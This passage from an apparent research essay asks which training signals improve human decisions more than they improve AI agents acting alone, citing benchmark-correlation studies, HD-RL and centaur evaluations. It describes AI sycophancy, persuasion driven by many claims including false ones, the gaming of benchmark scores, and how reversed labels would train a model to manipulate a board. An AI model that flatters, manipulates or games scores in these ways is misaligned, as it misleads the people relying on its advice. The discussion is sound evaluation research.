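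The last requirement is that companies invest too little in the signal, so that outside groups can make a difference. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have excess incentives to automate work instead of augmenting it. If he is right, companies will underinvest in signals that improve human decisions. The time needed to collect these signals is another reason to expect this. Shu and colleagues took four months to collect their first set of human decisions, whereas a computer can test a patch in seconds. But AI companies also sell advice and will copy a method that customers pay for, so a signal may meet this requirement for only a few years.

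### A test with matched models

Nobody can tell from a reward's formula how much of the gain will reach people. A more general version of the experiment proposed for forecasting rewards could measure it in four steps:

1. Researchers train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing power. One copy gets the new signal. The other gets the reward that its developer would otherwise have used.
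2. They randomly assign people to do a set of tasks with the first copy, with the second copy or without AI.
3. Each copy does the same tasks alone.
4. Both copies take standard agent benchmarks, such as tests of software engineering and office work.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends random assignment for measuring how access to AI changes what people achieve. The agent benchmarks are needed because training on one task can improve a model's performance on others. Training on merger memos might make the model no better at choosing mergers on its own but better at planning software projects, and the first three steps would miss that improvement.

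Giving the second copy coin-flip rewards, as in the forecasting version, would show only whether the content of the signal matters. Testing whether the signal favors people in the counterfactual sense requires a more demanding comparison with whatever the developer would have done instead.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, proposed much of the human part of this test. They want researchers to adopt "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the proposal, writes the result as

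Y = f(K, L)

where K is the computing budget, L is the number of minutes of human time and Y is how well the task gets done. Then f(0, L) is the score of a person alone, f(K, 0) is the score of the AI alone and f(K, L) is the score of the two together. With 1 for the copy that has the new signal and 0 for the copy that lacks it, the differential effect is

D = [f₁(K, L) − f₀(K, L)] − [f₁(K, 0) − f₀(K, 0)]

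The score of people alone again cancels out.

People's accuracy without AI may change over several years. Berger and colleagues warn that people's decision-making skills may deteriorate when they rely on AI advice. If a board's accuracy falls from 60% to 50% without the tool and stays at 66% with it, measured uplift rises from 6 points to 16, although nobody is making better decisions. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* suggests detecting this by giving people similar problems without AI before and after they use the system. It proposes starting with real bug reports from open-source software and four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people working alongside AI, and people and AI taking turns.

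Like the forecasting version, the test has to be large. If the new signal raised uplift by 5 points and solo performance by 1 point, with standard errors of 2 and 1, the estimate of D would be 4. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 8.4, so the true effect could be zero.

### What "Safetywashing" found

AI safety researchers have already had to separate progress on safety from general progress in capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

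Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability. To give each model a single capability score, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking.

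About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of moral knowledge. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two safety tests were no more distinctive than ordinary ones. Tests of bias mostly had low correlations with capability. The correlation was −67% on a test of sycophancy, so more capable models tended to flatter their users more. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that general progress does not automatically make advice more honest.

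The same method could provide an easy first check on uplift. Researchers would rank several existing models by how much each helps people, then compare that ranking with one based on general capability. If the two rankings agree closely, uplift is probably rising with general progress already, and a new signal would have to raise uplift faster than that trend. Uplift may track capability today only because hardly anyone has trained models for uplift, so the check cannot replace the experiment with matched models.

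Such correlations can change greatly with the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) later tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. With seven models, two of the benchmarks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. A study of uplift that compared only a few models could easily find a correlation that arose by chance.

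The choice of score matters just as much. In one of the benchmarks, models judge whether records of an agent's behavior are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. An adviser could exploit a test of merger decisions in the same way. If 70 of 100 possible mergers are bad, it would get 70% right by always advising against buying. Averaging its accuracy on bad mergers (100%) with its accuracy on good ones (0%) would lower its score to 50%, the same as random guessing.

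*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated. Training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general improvement. Deliberate training can therefore change one property of a model more than the rest, which is what a signal for uplift would have to do.

### Five candidates

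The table compares five proposals with the requirements. Most of its entries are judgments, because nobody has run the full test on any of them.

| Candidate | Rewards a person's decision | Gain needs a person | Hard to reuse for acting | Follows the truth | Not supplied anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting rewards with automatic questions | No | Mostly no | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Expert-trained judges | No | Mostly no | No | Partly | Doubtful |
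| Rewards on human decisions | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes, with honest labels | Probably |
| Evaluations of human-AI teams | Yes | Depends on the task | Partly | Depends on the scoring | Probably |
| Experiments on arguments | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes | Probably |

**Forecasting rewards** are the most firmly tied to the truth, and automatic question generation makes them plentiful. But they score the model's own probability, which a program can act on immediately. Ren and colleagues' results give another reason to expect agents to benefit. Across language models, the Brier score on a general-knowledge test had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a direct measure of calibration.

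The Brier score behaves this way because it adds calibration error to a second term, which falls as a forecaster gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another who says 90% or 10% each time and is right nine times in ten is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, which is better. The difference comes entirely from knowing more about the events, which helps an agent as much as a person. Rewarding calibration alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the forecaster who always says 50% would get a perfect score.

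Automatically generated questions could still be used with a different reward. AI systems would write questions about the coming week, and people would read a model's notes and make their own forecasts. Once the answers were known, the model would be rewarded based on how accurate those forecasts were.

**Expert-trained judges** score writing regardless of who will use it. The same judge can rate a memo for a board or an agent's plan, so this candidate fails on reuse. Its scores are also only as accurate as the experts' opinions. Instead of the memo, experts could rate the reasons directors give for their decisions after reading it. That would reward the effect on people, but every example would then need a reader as well as an expert, which would raise the cost, and low cost is the main attraction of a trained judge.

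**Rewards on human decisions**, as in HD-RL, meet the most requirements. A developer could easily replace the reader's decision with the model's own, but this would give agents nothing new, because the correct answers in the data already made an ordinary verifiable reward possible. The method fails where there are no correct answers, as with most of a merger memo. Shu and colleagues also did not report how well their trained model does alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain needs a person.

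**Evaluations of human-AI teams** are not yet training signals, because a trial with hundreds of people gives one score for a whole model, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. Haupt and Brynjolfsson hope such evaluations will influence developers more indirectly. Haupt argues that developers who measure how well models do human tasks will make models better at those tasks instead of better at working with people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own evaluations are still in preparation.

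A team score can also rise for the wrong reason, since a more capable AI usually improves the team's result by doing more of the work. One remedy is to rank systems by how much each extra minute of human time adds to the team's score, a quantity that Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project would report. But developers could exploit that measure too. If two systems both score 84 with a person but score 80 and 60 alone, the weaker one makes human time look far more valuable without helping anyone more. An evaluation therefore has to report separate scores for the person, the AI and the team.

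Experience with safety benchmarks suggests that people may not follow such instructions. Ren and colleagues describe benchmark designers who warned against misleading uses of their scores, and later researchers who ignored the warnings. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), developers of safety benchmarks often did not know whether or how anyone was using their work.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, built an evaluation of this kind for programming. They took ordinary programming problems and added vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code. They kept a type of problem only if a widely used AI agent solved at most 5% of its versions and other leading agents solved at most 10%. Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks alone and two with an AI assistant. They completed 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90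 with the assistant. The best agent working alone completed 3 of 450.

The gain for people is real, but the agents' low score is weak evidence of how well they program in general, because Luo and colleagues chose problems that agents could not solve. About half of the participants adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had suggested. The assistant evidently had good ideas that agents could not turn into finished programs by themselves. Hidden tests grade every task automatically, so a developer could also use them to train agents. Luo and colleagues hope their work will help produce "truly autonomous coding agents".

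Finnveden's essay for Forethought proposes **experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth**. If they showed that directors decide better when a memo presents the strongest objection first, that finding would help advisers but do almost nothing for an agent that buys companies on its own. Someone would still have to turn the findings into training rewards, and they may hold only for the topics tested. The most serious weakness is that a technique that makes true claims convincing may work equally well for false ones.

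Finnveden therefore wants to measure what he calls asymmetric persuasion, the gap between how well an AI system can persuade people of true things and how well it can persuade them of anything. An argument is useful for training if it widens that gap.

### Training persuasion instead of good decisions

Rewarding a model for people's decisions could teach it to manipulate them. HD-RL's reward is 1 + log q, where q is the predicted probability that the reader chooses the correct answer. Suppose a merger is a bad idea, and one memo would give the board a 90% chance of buying while another would give it a 20% chance. The first memo earns −1.30 and the second 0.78, so training favors the second. If a dishonest adviser records "buy" as the correct answer, the first memo earns 0.89 and the second −0.61. Changing only the label makes the same procedure train the model to persuade the board to buy.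 Shu and colleagues mention earlier research that used models of human behavior to push people toward a chosen decision.

AI systems are already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI changed their ratings by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to a professional fundraiser raised donations by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

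The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the speaker had lied, and false claims were as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as true claims were. A developer who rewarded advice for seeming informative would therefore reward false claims too.

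HD-RL adds less to this danger than its formula suggests. Someone who wants to persuade people can record whether they change their minds, without needing the correct answers that make HD-RL expensive. The data on how people respond is more worrying, because a manipulator could reuse it. Shu and colleagues have released theirs, along with the trained model. Data on how people respond to hints for spotting AI-written posts is fairly harmless, but similar data on how directors or ministers respond to advice would not be.

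Evaluators could test for this by training one copy of a model with correct labels and another with reversed labels, then giving people advice from each. If advice from the first copy raised readers' accuracy by ten points and advice from the second lowered it by two, that form of advice would be more persuasive when it was correct. If advice from the second lowered it by ten, the form would be as persuasive for false conclusions as for true ones, and its safety would depend entirely on who chose the labels.

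Limits on length might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But shorter advice may leave out something a board needs to know. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a board may vote on a merger the day after it reads the memo, before the effect has had time to fade.

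### Simulated people

Nobody read the hints that HD-RL's model wrote during reinforcement learning, because the human response model supplied the rewards. If a developer can simulate people well enough to train a system with the simulation, the finished system may not need people either. It could write the advice, predict what the person would decide and carry out that decision.

This would usually be a poor way to build an agent. In the HD-RL experiment, the model trained with a verifiable reward was far more accurate on its own than readers were with HD-RL's hints, so an agent that imitated those readers would do worse than that model.

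Imitating people makes sense only where they contribute something, which is also where a simulation is most likely to fall short. HD-RL's response model was given the post and the hints but no information about the reader. A simulated director would have no record that the competitor's best engineers plan to leave, unless someone had written it down. People's advantage over simulations shrinks as companies record more of what their employees know and give AI systems access to it.

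A more immediate problem is that the simulation may be wrong. According to the Stanford page, no widely trusted simulators of people exist yet. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* says that current ones probably understate people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety. It recommends using simulators for quick screening, then testing with real participants before a system is deployed. Developers also need to confirm that a substitute measures what they think it does before they train a model against it. For HD-RL, that would mean regularly collecting new human decisions about the trained model's own hints, because those hints may differ from any that the response model was trained on.

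### When AI does better alone

Uplift may not last if AI working alone outperforms people who use it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people's and language models' predictions of which new ventures would do well. Combining the best human's predictions with the best model's was no better than using the model alone, and adding weaker forecasters to stronger ones generally made the results worse. The study combined predictions made separately by people and models, so it doesn't show what would happen if they worked together. Luo and colleagues likewise call the need for collaboration "model-relative". They tested agents available in July 2025, and current agents can probably solve some of the problems those agents could not.

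But uplift measures how much better people with the tool do than people without it, so it doesn't disappear when the AI outperforms both groups. If a board is right 70% of the time alone and 85% of the time with an AI adviser, the uplift is 15 points, even if the adviser alone is right 95% of the time. The adviser's higher accuracy weakens the argument for letting the board decide, but a company may still want directors to do so because they are legally responsible, or because the choice depends on what the owners want as well as what will succeed.

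Even a temporary gain can matter. Finnveden expects the most important decisions about AI to come around the time it becomes able to do almost all economically valuable work. If people make those decisions, a signal that improves their judgment for three years may be worth more than one that arrives later and lasts longer. This is a reason to measure uplift on decisions that people are likely to keep making, such as whether to allow a dangerous kind of research, rather than on tasks that agents are about to take over.

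### Access and adoption

Better training helps only the people who use the resulting tool. Suppose a tool raises the accuracy of merger decisions by 6 points, but only one board in ten uses it. The average gain across all boards is 0.6 points. A new training signal that doubles the tool's benefit would raise the average gain to 1.2 points, while persuading more boards to use the old tool, so that four in ten do, would raise it to 2.4.

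Wider adoption also leaves the model unchanged, so it raises uplift without raising solo performance. By the definition of D, giving more people an existing tool favors people more reliably than most new training signals do. A better tool and wider adoption can still reinforce each other. With both, the average gain is 4.8 points, and boards have more reason to adopt a tool that clearly improves their decisions.

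The same improvement could become a source of power if access to it is unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever can use the most persuasive systems may gain influence. Even if everyone has access, the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems argue for. Finnveden hopes that AI companies, governments and opposition parties will get strong advice tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

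The fastest way to reach many people is probably through the general assistants they already use. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites Anthropic's classification of 52% of the tasks people bring to its models as augmenting human work, up from 47% in 2025. If a developer trained a general model with a signal for better human decisions, those users would benefit without finding or buying a new product. But agents that run on the same model would receive the new training at the same time, so the developer would need to measure its effect on them beforehand.
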